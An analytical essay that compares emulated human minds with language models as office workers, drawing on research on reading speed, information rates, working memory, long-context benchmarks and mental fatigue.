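Part of the limit on reading speed seems to come from eye movement. Readers take in about seven letters at a time and move their eyes to a new spot roughly four times a second. That is 1,680 letters a minute, or 280 words at six characters per word, including the space. An emulation has no physical eyes, so an operator could flash words one after another in the middle of its visual field.

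Reading without eye movements would help somewhat. According to Education Progress, a 2018 study by He and colleagues estimated that people could read at most 800 words a minute this way, at the best print size. That is more than three times the average reading speed, but most people could not keep it up through a day of reading contracts.

Experiments on listening suggest that the main bottleneck is in the brain. In 1982 Carver presented hundred-word passages at speeds from about 80 to 500 words a minute, some on a screen and some as speech, and tested how much people understood. A faster passage delivers more words, but people grasp a smaller share of them. The amount understood per minute peaked at about 300 words a minute for both reading and listening.

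Other researchers put the best listening speed lower, and an earlier review found that comprehension of speech drops more steeply above about 275 words a minute. A more recent study, *A Lingering Question Addressed*, again found that silent reading rates and the most efficient listening rates are very similar. This suggests that the main limit on reading speed is probably how the brain processes language, which a faithful emulation would reproduce. If the main limit were eye movements, people should be able to follow sped-up speech much faster than they read.

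Training does not seem to remove the limit on reading speed. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner et al.) reviews the evidence on speed reading and concludes that people are unlikely to double or triple their speed and still understand the text as well. People who skim get through a document faster with moderate comprehension, which is often all that a job requires. The way to read faster without losing comprehension is to become better at the language, for instance by learning more words. An employer could therefore gain a little by copying someone with a huge vocabulary, but the whole normal range of reading speeds spans less than a factor of two.

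### Ten bits a second

Reading is one of many tasks in which people process information slowly. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that people process about 10 bits a second across a wide range of tasks. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can identify one item from about a million, which is why a good player can usually win at Twenty Questions.

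Their main example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. With five characters to a word, that makes ten keystrokes a second. Each keystroke carries much less information than a free choice from the whole keyboard, because the letters already typed make the next one fairly easy to guess. On average, an English character carries only about one bit. So the typist's rate is

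2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure covers only information relevant to the task, meaning how much uncertainty about the outcome a person removes each second. In typing, for example, the choice of key counts because it changes the document, but pressing the same key a little harder does not.

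Most people type much more slowly than the expert. The New York Times (2024) describes a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words a minute, which would be about 4 bits a second. At that speed, an emulation would need more than three subjective hours to type a 10,000-word report, even if it already knew every sentence.

Connecting an emulation straight to a computer might not make it much faster than a person using their fingers, because the brain also takes in information slowly. Zheng and Meister cite a competition in which players study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, which works out at about 12 bits a second with almost no movement. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in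 about 18 bits a second. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that the fingers and larynx are not a tight bottleneck, because the brain takes in task information at about the same rate as the body acts on it.

Zheng and Meister estimate that people read at 28 to 45 bits a second, assuming that each fixation lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds and covers seven to nine new letters. This implies 336 to 540 words a minute, far above Brysbaert's average of 238. At that average, the same method gives about 20 bits a second, twice the expert typist's rate.

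Other experiments give somewhat different numbers, so the figure of 10 bits a second is best read as an order of magnitude. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it, and estimated the capacity of deliberate mental control at 3 to 4 bits a second. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) found that the information rate rises with task difficulty, which is evidence against a single fixed limit.

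Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, has a more basic objection. He told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He and Pruszynski later published a response in *Nature Neuroscience*, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". Cook (2026) cites it in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* as an example of resistance to Zheng and Meister's claim.

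Sauerbrei is probably right about bodies, and this would matter for an emulation that controlled a robot on a building site, but it makes little difference to desk work. A lawyer's unconscious control of posture adds nothing to a contract, and typing speed already includes any value from unconscious control of the fingers. Sauerbrei himself called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that the limit is roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation.

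### A lifetime of learning in four gigabytes

At 10 bits a second, someone who never slept would take in about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits in a hundred years, which is less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister use this as an upper bound on what a person can learn in a lifetime. Their own figures make that bound a little low, since the card champion's rate would give about 7 gigabytes and their top reading rate about 18. Any of these totals would fit on a cheap memory stick, and real people would learn less because they sleep and forget.

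People may also absorb a lot without noticing it. Zheng and Meister reply with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains partly rewired themselves to suit a world where the orientations of edges spanned only about 40 of the usual 180 degrees. Even if a kitten's brain adapted perfectly, it gained only log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about 2 bits.

The calculation concerns the slant of edges, which is unusually simple to learn. Learning to recognise a few hundred faces, or to tell from a colleague's tone that a project is in trouble, must take much more than 2 bits, and people do much of this learning without trying. Zheng and Meister accept that some unconscious process could conceivably get around the limit, though they know of no convincing proposal for one. The limit is therefore fairly solid for what people learn by studying, but much less so for what they pick up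 by being around others.

### Reading what a language model has read

Developers measure training text in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an open model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If we round this down to 15 trillion and assume about 0.75 English words per token, the training text contains 11.25 trillion words. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a similar figure, about 0.77 words per token. A person reading 238 words a minute would need 47 billion minutes, or about 90,000 years without a break, to read it all.

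Some newer models were trained on more than twice as much text. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion tokens for the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4-Pro model. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) gives 36 trillion for a small model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, among the largest figures any developer has disclosed. The same calculation for each gives these reading times.

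| Training text | One reader at human speed | One reader at 1,000 times human speed | A million copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens | 90,000 years | 90 years | 33 days |
| 33 trillion (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 198,000 years | 198 years | 72 days |
| 36 trillion (Qwen3) | 216,000 years | 216 years | 79 days |

The larger collections are multilingual, so converting their tokens to words is less precise, and most emulations could read only part of the text.

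A speed-up and a million copies together would cut the outside time for the 15-trillion-token job to about 47 minutes, but the reading would still take about 790 million subjective hours in total. At the Metaculus forecasters' central estimate of $5,300 per subjective hour, this would cost about $4 trillion. Even at $1 an hour, it would cost nearly $800 million.

The single fast reader would live through 90,000 subjective years, and Hanson expects an emulation to become uncompetitive after a few subjective centuries. Each of the million copies would have read about 11 million words, or about 120 ordinary books, and wouldn't know what the others had read unless they found a way to pool it. Running instances of a language model, by contrast, share all of their training.

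### How much of the text a model keeps

A language model adjusts the same weights for every passage in its training text, instead of storing each passage separately. As a result, it usually retains little of a sentence that occurs once, but it may be able to recite a famous speech that occurs thousands of times.

A model is usually far too small to store all the text it is trained on. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the main training text of Olmo 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, at 5.93 trillion tokens, or 23.7 terabytes at four bytes per token. At the usual two bytes each, the weights take up 14 gigabytes, so the text is about 1,700 times larger. Raw file size exaggerates the gap, because English is predictable and can be compressed. But even compressed to one bit per character, the text would take up about 2.8 terabytes,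 or 200 times the size of the model.

A model also can't use all of its weights' storage as memory. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues measured how much models can memorise by training hundreds of small ones on random strings, which contain no patterns and so can be predicted only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Models trained on too much ordinary text to memorise memorised less of each document and relied more on general patterns.

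At 3.6 bits per weight, Olmo 7B could hold about 3 gigabytes, close to Zheng and Meister's bound for a human lifetime. Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, so it could hold about 450 gigabytes, more than a hundred times that bound. That would still be only about 6 percent of the information in its training text. The largest model in the experiment had only 1.5 billion weights, so the figure for Kimi K2 is a long extrapolation.

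The figure of 90,000 years therefore overstates a language model's advantage in knowledge. The model mostly retains what the text repeats, such as grammar, common facts and standard methods, along with scattered details of rarer things. An emulation would still face a formidable competitor, something like a hundred well-read people whose knowledge is patchy in places.

### How little text people need

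The best defense of emulations is that people don't need to read 15 trillion tokens. A child becomes fluent after hearing about 100 million words, or fewer. Kimi K2's training text was more than 100,000 times as long. If emulations learn from far less material than their rivals do, slow reading is much less of a disadvantage than the table suggests.

The same is true of professional skill. A trainee who became a lawyer after reading for three hours a day, 300 days a year, for ten years would have read about 130 million words, or roughly a thousandth of 1 percent of Kimi K2's training text. An emulation of that lawyer would already have this education, and could learn a neighbouring field from perhaps a few million more words.

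Ordinary language models learn slowly at first. *Reading Without a Reader* gives scores for Pythia-160m, a small model, on a test that pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, where guessing would score 50 percent. The model scored 44 percent after about 100 million words, 60 percent after about 400 million and 76 percent after about 52 billion. But the first score is poor evidence of what a network could do with 100 million words, because it comes from the very start of a training run planned for far more text.

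The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition first held in 2023, is a fairer test. Researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a separate category. The organisers reported that the first round's winning designs scored higher on the competition's tests of grammar and language understanding than models trained on trillions of words. So a good deal of the apparent gap arose because developers had no reason to limit how much text they used.

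That doesn't make the networks equal to children, because the winners could go over the same text many times. The organisers later limited entrants to ten passes. The tests also require much less knowledge than a profession does. Law students regularly learn contract law from 100 million words, which no BabyLM entrant has done.

On the other hand, the law students had sensory experience as well as text to learn from. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 84 million seconds. Zheng and Meister estimate that one optic nerve carries up to 100 megabits a second, so by that age it could have carried as much as 1,000 terabytes of raw visual signal, over forty times the size of Olmo's training text. Most of that signal is highly repetitive, and Zheng and Meister would say that the child keeps almost none of it. But seeing and handling things may well make words much easier to learn.

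Evolution also contributed to the human advantage. The human genome holds at most about 0.8 gigabytes, so it can't contain much detailed knowledge, but a good learning method may not take many bits to specify. Researchers don't know how much of the advantage comes from each source. An emulation would inherit both, and nobody knows how to give them to a neural network.

Emulations would already be educated and language models already trained when an employer started using them, so the employer would care mainly about how much new material each needs to become useful in a particular job. There is much less evidence about this than about learning a language from scratch. Trained language models can learn some things quickly, though, and can often pick up a new format or procedure from a handful of examples in the context window.

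### Learning on the job

Most companies want a worker who is better in the third month than in the first. An emulation would improve as people do if engineers had modelled learning accurately.

A language model in use normally has fixed weights, but it can still improve by using the information in its context window. DeepSeek lists a window of one million tokens for its V4 models, or about 750,000 words, which an emulation would take 52 subjective hours to read. A model can therefore start work with more company documents in its context than an emulation could read in a subjective working week.

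The model's advantage shrinks as the job goes on. In a working year of 2,000 hours, someone who did nothing but read would get through about 29 million words, enough to fill the model's context window 38 times. Operators can have the model write notes for its later sessions or search its old records. This works well for facts, such as a client's fee arrangement, but less well for a skill that the worker can't put into words, such as judging when a particular client is about to lose patience.

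A developer can also train the model further on records of its work, which does change the weights. But the records of one job are a small amount of data for such training, and further training can damage skills the model already had, so the developer has to check for that before putting the new version to work. A person can learn from a single meeting, usually without losing other skills.

If emulations learn better than language models in any way, it is probably in learning gradually from a modest amount of experience. Starting a rested copy from the same snapshot every morning would lose this advantage, which hardly matters for routine claims but makes it a poor choice for a job that takes months to understand.

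Developers would earn a lot of money by making language models learn this way too, and may well manage it before anyone builds an emulation.

### Which jobs reward which kind of learning

Suppose a company wants 10 million words of contracts checked before a merger. An emulation would need 700 subjective hours just to read them. A language model would process about 13 million tokens, which would cost about $23 at the price The Decoder lists for V4-Pro, $1.74 per million input tokens. To match that, the emulation would have to cost about three cents per subjective hour. The contracts wouldn't all fit in the model's context window at once, so it would need at least fourteen separate passes and might miss a conflict between two distant clauses. However, the company could repeat the check many times and still spend very little.

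The handicap grows quickly with the share of working time an emulation spends reading. By the earlier formula, it is about 1.4 at 30 percent and 10 at 90 percent. Patent searches, scientific literature reviews and checks of a company's archives are near the high end, as is any job in which the useful fact could be almost anywhere, such as diagnosing a rare disease from published case reports.

An emulation could give the reading to a language model and read only the summary, as people increasingly do. For an experienced lawyer who needs ten pages out of ten thousand, this would remove most of the handicap. But the language model would then be doing most of the work, and the emulation would be useful only if its judgement about those ten pages was better than the model's.

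Emulations would have a better chance in jobs that require little reading. A manager who joins a family firm has to learn who trusts whom and which written rules everyone ignores. A technician learns the quirks of one ageing machine, and a negotiator learns the habits of one opponent. The relevant experience may amount to a few hundred conversations or a few dozen failures, and most of it is never written down. Reading at 238 words a minute is not much of a drawback in these jobs, because most of the work is learning from a small number of cases.

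Some of these jobs would change once software did more of the work around them. Zheng and Meister point out that roads and intersections suit human drivers, who process 10 bits a second, and that engineers could redesign them for much faster machines once people no longer drove. Office work could also be reorganized around faster machines. A negotiator who can learn an opponent's habits over six meetings would be much less valuable if two programs could replace those meetings by exchanging a thousand draft agreements in a morning.

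## What a small working memory would cost

A negotiator comparing two draft agreements has to keep the relevant terms of both in working memory. According to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, items there last only about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person keeps refreshing them, for example by silently repeating a phone number.

### From seven items to four chunks

The simplest test of working memory is to read out random digits, ask people to repeat them in order, and lengthen the list until they fail. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven items. An item can be a chunk, a group the person already knows as a unit. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but four chunks.

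In 2001 Nelson Cowan revised the estimate to four chunks, give or take one. People reach seven when they can rehearse the list or group its items, and about four when experimenters prevent both. In an experiment by Chen and Cowan, described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who were prevented from rehearsing silently recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair.

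Capacity also depends on the material. People can recall about eight digits or six words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. A legal clause has more detail than a digit, so four clauses at once is probably a generous estimate for a lawyer.

### What causes the limit

Psychologists disagree about why working memory is limited, and each explanation predicts different mistakes. On the slot theory, working memory has a fixed number of slots that each hold one chunk. With four slots, an emulated lawyer who read a fifth clause would lose one of the first four entirely. On the shared-resource theory, the lawyer could keep all five but would remember each less precisely, and might recall a 30-day deadline as 60 days. On the interference theory, the items disturb one another, so the lawyer might attach the deadline from one clause to another.

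An older theory is that memories fade unless people rehearse them. *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?* (Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues, 2016) compared fading, shared resources (with slots as a variant) and interference against the same large set of findings. It concluded that fading can't explain the limit for verbal material. A shared resource remains possible but has trouble with several findings, and interference fits best, though it also has difficulties.

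A faithful emulation would have the same limit whichever explanation is right, and running it faster would not help. Neither the number of slots nor the overlap between memories depends on the speed of the hardware. Fading does depend on time, but a sped-up emulation would forget and rehearse faster in the same proportion. (Engineers might be able to enlarge working memory by altering the emulation, which is a different matter from running it faster.)

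Putting the whole contract on a large screen might not help much either. Oberauer and colleagues see reasons to think the limit also applies to visible information when someone has to use several pieces of it together.

### One decision at a time

People also struggle to make two decisions at once. In a typical experiment, someone presses one key to classify a tone and another to classify a letter. If the letter appears very soon after the tone, the second response comes late, apparently because the brain has to finish choosing the first response before it can choose the second. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

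Zheng and Meister argue that the same is true of thinking that involves no movement. Even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one at a time, although a player who could examine them all in parallel would have a powerful advantage. Zheng and Meister suggest this is because brains first evolved to steer an animal that could only be in one place at a time, and abstract thought reuses the same machinery.

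It is not clear whether this limit and the limit on storage have a common cause. *Declarative and Procedural Working Memory* (Oberauer, 2010) notes that separate research traditions have studied the two. An emulation would inherit both either way. Running the emulation 1,000 times faster would shorten a 0.3-second delay to 0.3 milliseconds of outside time, but the emulation would still have to make the two decisions one after the other.

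An operator could start two copies and give one decision to each. This works well for answering two unrelated clients but less well for deciding how two problems affect each other, because one mind still has to combine the results.

### Checking forty clauses against one another

Suppose a contract has 40 clauses of 150 words each, and any two might conflict. There are 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs to check.

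An emulated lawyer who can hold four clauses in mind could read three, then read the other 37 one at a time, comparing each with those three. The lawyer would then do the same with the next three clauses and the ones that remain, and so on. This takes 286 clause readings, compared with 40 for a mind that could hold the whole contract. At 238 words a minute, the reading takes three hours instead of 25 minutes. If judging each pair takes another 15 seconds, the 780 comparisons add about 3.3 hours.

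The lawyer could reread less by writing a 15-word summary of each clause, comparing the summaries, and returning to the full text for one pair in twenty. Typing the summaries at the average speed of 51 words a minute would take 12 minutes.

| Way of working | Reading and notes | Comparing | Total | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 clauses in mind | 0.4 hours | 3.3 hours | 3.7 hours | 1 |
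| Four clauses in mind, no notes | 3.0 hours | 3.3 hours | 6.3 hours | 1.7 |
| Two clauses in mind, no notes | 8.6 hours | 3.3 hours | 11.9 hours | 3.2 |
| Four in mind, with summaries | 1.7 hours | 3.3 hours | 5.0 hours | 1.4 |

The hours are subjective, and the handicap is the total divided by the 3.7 hours in the first row. The 15 seconds per pair is a guess. If each comparison took a minute, the handicap for four clauses without notes would drop from 1.7 to 1.2, because the lawyer would spend most of the time thinking instead of rereading. A small working memory is therefore the biggest handicap when there are many quick comparisons.

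The table leaves out mistakes. A summary might omit the exception that causes a conflict, so the lawyer would never look at the full text. Some conflicts also involve more than two clauses. There are 9,880 possible groups of three, which would take 41 hours to judge at 15 seconds each. There are 658,008 groups of five, and the lawyer couldn't hold all five clauses of any group in working memory at once. Real lawyers first check the kinds of clause they know tend to clash instead of working through every group, which is quick but can miss an unusual conflict.

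A language model reads the contract as about 8,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of a million-token context window. As the model processes each token, it weights every earlier token and combines their contents accordingly, a step called attention, so any clause can affect how it processes any later one. At the V4-Pro price of $1.74 per million tokens, reading the contract once costs a little over a cent.

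The model may still fail to judge some pairs properly. To make sure it considers each one, an operator can ask 780 separate questions, each with two clauses attached. That comes to about 312,000 tokens of contract text, or 54 cents, plus the cost of the instructions and answers. The operator can also ask the questions at the same time.

The operator of an emulation could do the same with 780 short-lived copies. Each would spend about 90 subjective seconds reading and judging its pair, so the job would take nearly 20 subjective hours in total, about four times as long as one lawyer working with summaries. The client would get the answer sooner but pay more.

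### What experts do with four chunks

Experts can hold more information in working memory because each of their chunks contains more. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds. A master could put about 16 pieces back in the right places, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared. Chase and Simon inferred that the master had learned many common groups of pieces and remembered each one as a single chunk.

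Chunks can also contain other chunks. *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Linhares, Chada and Aranha, 2011) gives the example of a paragraph, which people build from phrases, phrases from words, words from letters, and letters from pen strokes. An experienced lawyer might hold a standard confidentiality clause as one chunk and use another for how a particular version differs from it.

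In 1995 Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch argued that experts keep much of what they are working on in long-term memory, together with cues that let them retrieve it quickly. In an earlier experiment, a student who practised for about 230 hours went from recalling about seven digits to recalling 79, partly by treating groups of digits as running times. The student's span for letters stayed at about six.

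Memory athletes use a similar method. They imagine walking through a familiar neighbourhood and place the items along the route, where they can find them later. Zheng and Meister report a record of 1,467 binary digits memorised in five minutes.

This is the best reply on behalf of emulations, because the cost of such training, like that of a legal education, would be spread over all the copies. But the emulated lawyer would still need time to learn the new contract. If memorising it took an extra minute per clause, the whole check would take about 4.3 hours, a handicap of 1.2.

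But expertise helps only with the kind of material the expert has practised. Clauses written specially for one deal resemble the random chess positions more than the real ones. Retrieving clauses from long-term memory also doesn't let the lawyer think about ten of them at once.

### Notes and software at high speed

People already use paper, search engines and spreadsheets to do a lot of work that involves more information than they can keep in mind at once. An emulation could use the same tools, so it could do more than its working memory alone would allow.

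Language models provide some evidence that notes can replace a large memory. *You don't need long context* (2026) found that models lost little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks when researchers repeatedly replaced each model's growing text with a shorter summary. Performance on long software projects did not collapse even when a model took at most one action before starting again with a fresh context. Keeping the full text in context can also cost up to seven times as much on some leading open models.

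This suggests that much long work doesn't require holding all of it at once, which is encouraging for emulations. But the comparison is imperfect, because even a short context may contain thousands of words, while an emulation would have to work with about four chunks.

Software tools also seem slow to an emulation that runs fast. At a speed-up of 1,000, a search that takes a fifth of a second lasts more than three subjective minutes, long enough for the emulation to forget why it searched unless it had written the reason down. A language model that took five seconds to reply would keep it waiting for 83 subjective minutes. Notes stored on the same machine would probably be fast enough, but other tools would have to run much faster than people need them to.

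### How well language models use a long text

A model with a million-token window can accept far more text than it can use reliably. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The leading models were nearly perfect at finding a fact in the text but much worse at tracking something that changed, such as which cup hid a ball as the cups were swapped. Some benchmark scores fell by as much as 80 percent as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

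On inputs of 512,000 tokens, leading models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol were often no better than simple guessing strategies at tracking cups, piles of coins or market orders. An emulation with a pen could do the cup task by writing down the current positions and updating them after each swap. Reading that much text would take it about 27 subjective hours, but the task would require very little working memory.

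In ordinary use, the model could write a short program to track the cups. Yen and colleagues told it not to rely on code because many real situations are too loosely structured for that. In a negotiation, for example, what each side has conceded may depend on a remark that someone half withdrew an hour later. An emulation might well do better in such situations, at least until models improve.

In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) tested a search that is closer to the contract example. They gave models a list of about 26,000 random words, or 128,000 tokens, and asked for the one run of five words in alphabetical order. Claude Opus 4.6 found it 97 percent of the time. They then added eight near misses, each with one pair of words swapped. The score fell to 1 percent when the near misses were scattered through the list,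 but was 98 percent when they were close to the right answer.

The model could evidently tell a correct run from a near miss, but it had difficulty doing this in many distant places. Models failed most often because they used up their 16,000-token output allowance. A larger allowance helped GPT-5.4 but did not close the gap. In lists taken from real documents, scattered near misses reduced Opus 4.6's score only from 61 to 49 percent, so the artificial text may partly explain the collapse.

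The 40-clause contract is only a sixteenth as long as that list, but models can become somewhat less accurate even on short texts. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 fell as the input grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Both models used evidence in the middle of the input least. They might therefore be more likely to miss a conflict between clauses 18 and 23 than one between the first clause and the last, which is a reason to check the pairs separately.

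Newer models lose less accuracy as their input grows. In one test, GraphWalks, a model has to trace paths through a network described by a long list of links. Agentpedia reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 85.9 to 68.1 out of 100 as the list grew from 256,000 to a million tokens, while the later Claude Mythos 5's score fell from 91.1 to 79.4.

Actual legal work requires more than finding and comparing passages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on 1,235 legal tasks. Each task came with a set of documents, and the median task had 56 criteria for a good answer. The model met 90.8 percent of the criteria on average, but it met all of them on only 19.1 percent of the tasks, which is a serious weakness if one missed conflict can cause a merger to fail.

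If the model had an independent 9 percent chance of missing each criterion, it would complete a 56-criterion task perfectly less than 1 percent of the time. Its actual rate is much higher, which suggests that its mistakes are concentrated in some of the tasks. A second run may then repeat the first run's mistakes, so running the check a hundred times would help less than the low price suggests. Human lawyers also overlook things, so the scores alone don't show that an emulation would do better.

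### Language models on human memory tests

Researchers have also given language models the N-back task, a standard test of human working memory. People taking it see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. They get much worse as N grows, and they often fall for lures, which are letters that match one in a nearby but wrong position.

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave this task to 15 models and found a similar pattern. The models' median score for telling matches from non-matches, where 0 is chance, fell from 2.57 at one letter back to 0.91 at four and 0.52 at six. At two back, the models wrongly accepted a median of 79 percent of lures, which were letters that matched a neighbouring position, but only 4 percent of other non-matches.

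This is odd because the earlier letters were still in the context window. Gong examined the models' internals and found that when they missed a match, they had usually attended to the right letter. Sharpening attention raised the median score by only 0.05, while partly erasing the identities of the other letters raised it by 0.60. So the main problem seems to be interference from other items, which is also the explanation Oberauer and colleagues favour for people.

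The similarity has limits. Gong's largest model had 14 billion weights, far fewer than Kimi K2's trillion. An earlier study estimated GPT-3.5's working memory at about three items, close to the human figure, but *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) questioned this. It found that weak models often made errors as if they were comparing with the wrong position, while strong models consistently did the right task. Gong checked for this confusion and found it in only 14 of 90 cases.

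*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the N-back task doesn't test a model's working memory, because the model can look back at letters that a person would have to remember. The task instead tests how well the model uses its context window. A true test of working memory would require the model to keep track of something that appears nowhere in the text.

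Most office work allows looking back, so this difference favours language models in practice. A model processing clause 31 still has clause 7 in its context, while the emulated lawyer has to remember it or read it again. But if the two clauses are nearly identical, either the model or the lawyer could still confuse them.

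## Whether sleep, fatigue and motivation can be worked around

An emulated lawyer who spends five subjective hours checking clauses will be more tired at the end than at the start. The earlier cost formula is based on an emulation working 12 hours in every 24 and averaging 80 percent of its best performance. The 12 hours is Hanson's guess and the 80 percent is only illustrative, but research on tired people gives some idea of whether these figures are realistic.

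### What tiredness costs people

In one laboratory experiment, healthy adults spent 8, 6 or 4 hours a night in bed for two weeks, while others stayed awake for three nights in a row. Those who had 6 hours or less got steadily worse at every mental task they were given, and became as impaired as people who had missed up to two whole nights. They were largely unaware of this. They rated themselves sleepier at first, but their ratings then hardly changed while their performance kept falling.

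Lapses of attention increased almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who sleeps six hours a night exceeds that limit by about 2.2 hours a day, or 30 hours in two weeks. Cutting an emulation's sleep from eight hours to six would save its operator 8 percent of the running cost, but the emulation would be much less attentive and might sincerely report feeling fine.

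The body clock also raises and lowers alertness over the day, separately from the pressure to sleep that builds up with time awake. Van Dongen and Dinges (2005) report an experiment that tracked both effects, in which 13 people stayed awake for 88 hours and took a ten-minute attention test every two hours. A snapshot of an emulation would include the setting of its body clock, so every copy started from a snapshot taken at ten in the morning would feel as if it were ten in the morning.

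Long hours reduce productivity too. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) analysed 122 weekly records of hours and output from a British munitions factory in the First World War, where groups of workers averaged between 24 and 72.5 hours a week. Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers produced about as much in 56 hours as in 70. Working on Sundays reduced output by about 10 percent, even when total hours were the same.

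On these estimates, six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days, so an average hour in the longer week was about 68 percent as productive as one in the shorter week. An emulation that ran all week on either schedule would run for about 3.5 subjective hours per useful hour, compared with 2.5 in the earlier example. Hanson's 12 hours a day would come to 84 hours a week without a day off, more than any of these groups worked.

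The figures could overstate fatigue in emulations, because munitions work was physical and an emulation has no muscles to tire. They could also understate it, because the records leave out workers who were off sick and people may have pushed themselves harder in wartime. In a later paper, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), Pencavel adds that a long week can harm the next week's work by leaving too little time to recover.

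The evidence on mental work is more encouraging. In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control* (Wiehler et al., 2022), 40 people did memory and sorting tasks for six and a quarter hours. In the hard version, 24 people compared each letter with the one three places back, or sorted letters by a rule that changed 12 times in every 24 letters. The other 16 compared each letter with the previous one, or sorted by a rule that changed once. Both groups stayed above 80 percent accuracy all day. Their accuracy fell slightly, but no faster in the hard group, and both groups reported about the same increase in tiredness.

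After each block of work, participants chose between a small reward that came easily and €50 that required a long wait, a demanding task or a session on an exercise bike. Over the day, the hard group chose the small reward more and more often, while the other group hardly changed. Neither group became more reluctant to gamble, so the hard work seems to have specifically reduced people's willingness to wait or make an effort.

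This suggests that 80 percent may be too low for work that arrives at a fixed pace and too high for work where the employee decides how hard to try. An emulated lawyer could probably still compare two clauses correctly late in the day, but would be more likely to decide that the remaining pairs didn't need checking.

### Whether a program would get tired

If fatigue comes from chemistry, a program might not have it. Wiehler and colleagues used a brain scanner to measure chemicals in the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area that supports deliberate control. By the end of the day, the area contained more glutamate in people given hard mental tasks than in people given easy ones. Neurons use glutamate to signal to one another, but too much of it can poison them. The researchers proposed that glutamate builds up during hard thinking and triggers a mechanism that makes the area harder to use.

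In *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, Möller (2022) argued that the scans cannot show such a build-up. The difference between the groups was about 10 percent, or roughly 1 millimole per litre of brain tissue. The space outside cells is about a fifth of the tissue, so if all the extra glutamate were there, its concentration would be about 5 millimoles per litre. That is around a hundred times the level that kills neurons within minutes.

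Möller also pointed out that nobody scanned the participants before they started work, and that the difference arose because glutamate fell in the easy group. Perhaps those participants got used to their task. Möller still thought it plausible that hard thinking uses up some chemical resource. His objections do not apply to the change in people's choices, because that result did not come from the scans.

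The main alternative is that fatigue is part of how the brain decides what to do. Kurzban and Myers, in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, proposed that a task feels effortful because the brain compares its costs and benefits with those of other activities. Someone doing accounts can't use the same mental processes to plan a holiday at the same time. *Feeling the force* explains that even daydreaming counts as a forgone benefit, and that a hard task leaves less room for it. If the reward stays fixed, the balance of costs and benefits gets worse with time and people reduce their effort. The theory treats tiredness from lack of sleep as a separate matter.

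Better pay tends to improve the performance of exhausted people, so they can't have lost the ability to do the work. This supports the view that fatigue pushes people towards more rewarding activities. Wiehler and colleagues replied that a brain could switch to something more rewarding without producing a feeling of fatigue. They added that people with burnout or depression are often too fatigued to enjoy the activities that fatigue is supposed to free them for.

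Soutschek and Tobler (2020), in *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, used brain stimulation to disrupt part of the prefrontal cortex. People became less willing to make an effort for a given reward, but their choices showed a smaller increase in fatigue as they worked. This suggests that activity in the area helps to produce fatigue. It doesn't rule out a chemical cause, because a less active area might also build up less waste.

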